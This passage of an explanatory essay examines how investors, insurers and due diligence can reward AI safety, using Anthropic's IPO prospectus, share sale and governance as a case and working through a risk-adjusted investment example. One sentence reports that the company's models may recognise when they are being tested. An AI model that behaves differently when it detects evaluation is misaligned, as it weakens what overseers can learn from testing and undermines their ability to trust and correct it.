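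Cheap-talk theory implies that admissions like these should be more informative than praise, but a general warning reveals little about how Anthropic compares with its competitors, because companies going public routinely list everything that might go wrong. Its specific admissions are more useful. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, based on a draft that Reuters had seen, reports that Anthropic's models may recognise when the company is testing them, which seriously limits what the tests can show. The company called its safety work "resource-intensive" but did not say how much it spends on it. It had separately said that in a sample week in July, safety took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research.

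Investors can also use the prospectus to judge which promises to rely on. In thezvi's reading, Anthropic stands by its plan for embedded evaluators but will slow down only if the whole industry does. He thinks the company played down both the danger and its willingness to make sacrifices for safety. The law requires a company to inform potential shareholders, but not people its products might harm. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the prospectus covers risks to the public only briefly, and wants AI companies to produce a second prospectus about those risks.

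Investors still bought Anthropic's shares, which sold at $83, above the target range of $70 to $78, and closed 17% higher on the first day, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Yet The Paypers reports that prospective buyers had valued the company at up to $2 trillion in early October. They lowered their estimates after a briefing on its finances, and again after technology shares fell sharply on 5 November, neither of which had to do with a safety commitment.

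Shareholders who care about safety have little power over Anthropic. The seven founders together control 50.1% of the vote, and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects four of the seven directors. Public shareholders therefore can't force the company to keep or drop a costly safety commitment.

### Insurance and due diligence

Insurers and large investors may be able to examine a developer more closely than ordinary shareholders can. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, argue that insurance, auditing, purchasing standards and due diligence can all reward safe development. Due diligence is the investigation an investor makes before committing money. To show why financial actors should care about safety, they adjust the value of an investment for risk:

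risk-adjusted value = expected return − aversion to risk × variability of returns

Suppose a developer has an expected return of 10 and a variability of 6. An investor with a risk aversion of 0.5 would value it at 7 (10 − 0.5 × 6). A safety programme that costs 1 and cuts the variability to 2 would raise that value to 8 (9 − 0.5 × 2), so the investor should want the programme whether the developer chose it or a law required it. But for an investor with a risk aversion of 0.1, the programme would lower the value from 9.4 to 8.8. Tomei and colleagues observe that investors become less averse to risk when excitement about AI is high, so investors may put the least pressure on developers when developers are moving fastest.

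The formula also leaves out harm to other people unless somebody makes the company pay for it. If a company worth $1.5 trillion had a 1% chance of an accident that would wipe it out and do $10 trillion of damage to everyone else, its shareholders' expected loss would be $15 billion, because they can lose only what their shares are worth. The public's expected loss would be $100 billion. A $50 billion precaution that prevented the accident would be a bad investment for shareholders but a very good one for society. Tomei and colleagues accept that markets alone can't protect the public.

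Insurers have a direct reason to check a developer's claims, because they pay if those claims are wrong. They can charge careless customers more or refuse to cover them. In an example from Tomei and colleagues, commercial property owners facing higher premiums installed new roofs and made other improvements. Cyber insurers charge less for good security and turn away companies whose security is too weak. If an insurer inspected a developer and then offered it a low premium, the offer would be a costly signal to outsiders, since the insurer would lose money if it had misjudged the risk.

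AI is harder to insure than buildings. Insurers can't easily see why a model behaves as it does, and many businesses rely on the same few models, so one fault could produce thousands of claims at once. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its insurance might be inadequate if people sue over harm its models cause, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Tomei and colleagues suggest spreading such losses more widely through catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose money if a specified disaster happens.

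Investors who put in billions can ask for documents that the public never sees. AMD, Alphabet, Broadcom, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC agreed to buy $26 billion of Anthropic's shares privately when it listed. These companies also profit from Anthropic's growth as suppliers. Anthropic plans to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud computing and $31 billion on Microsoft's, and it depends on chips that TSMC makes. Their investment therefore doesn't necessarily show confidence in its safety, since they would have had a strong reason to invest even if they had never asked about its safety commitments.
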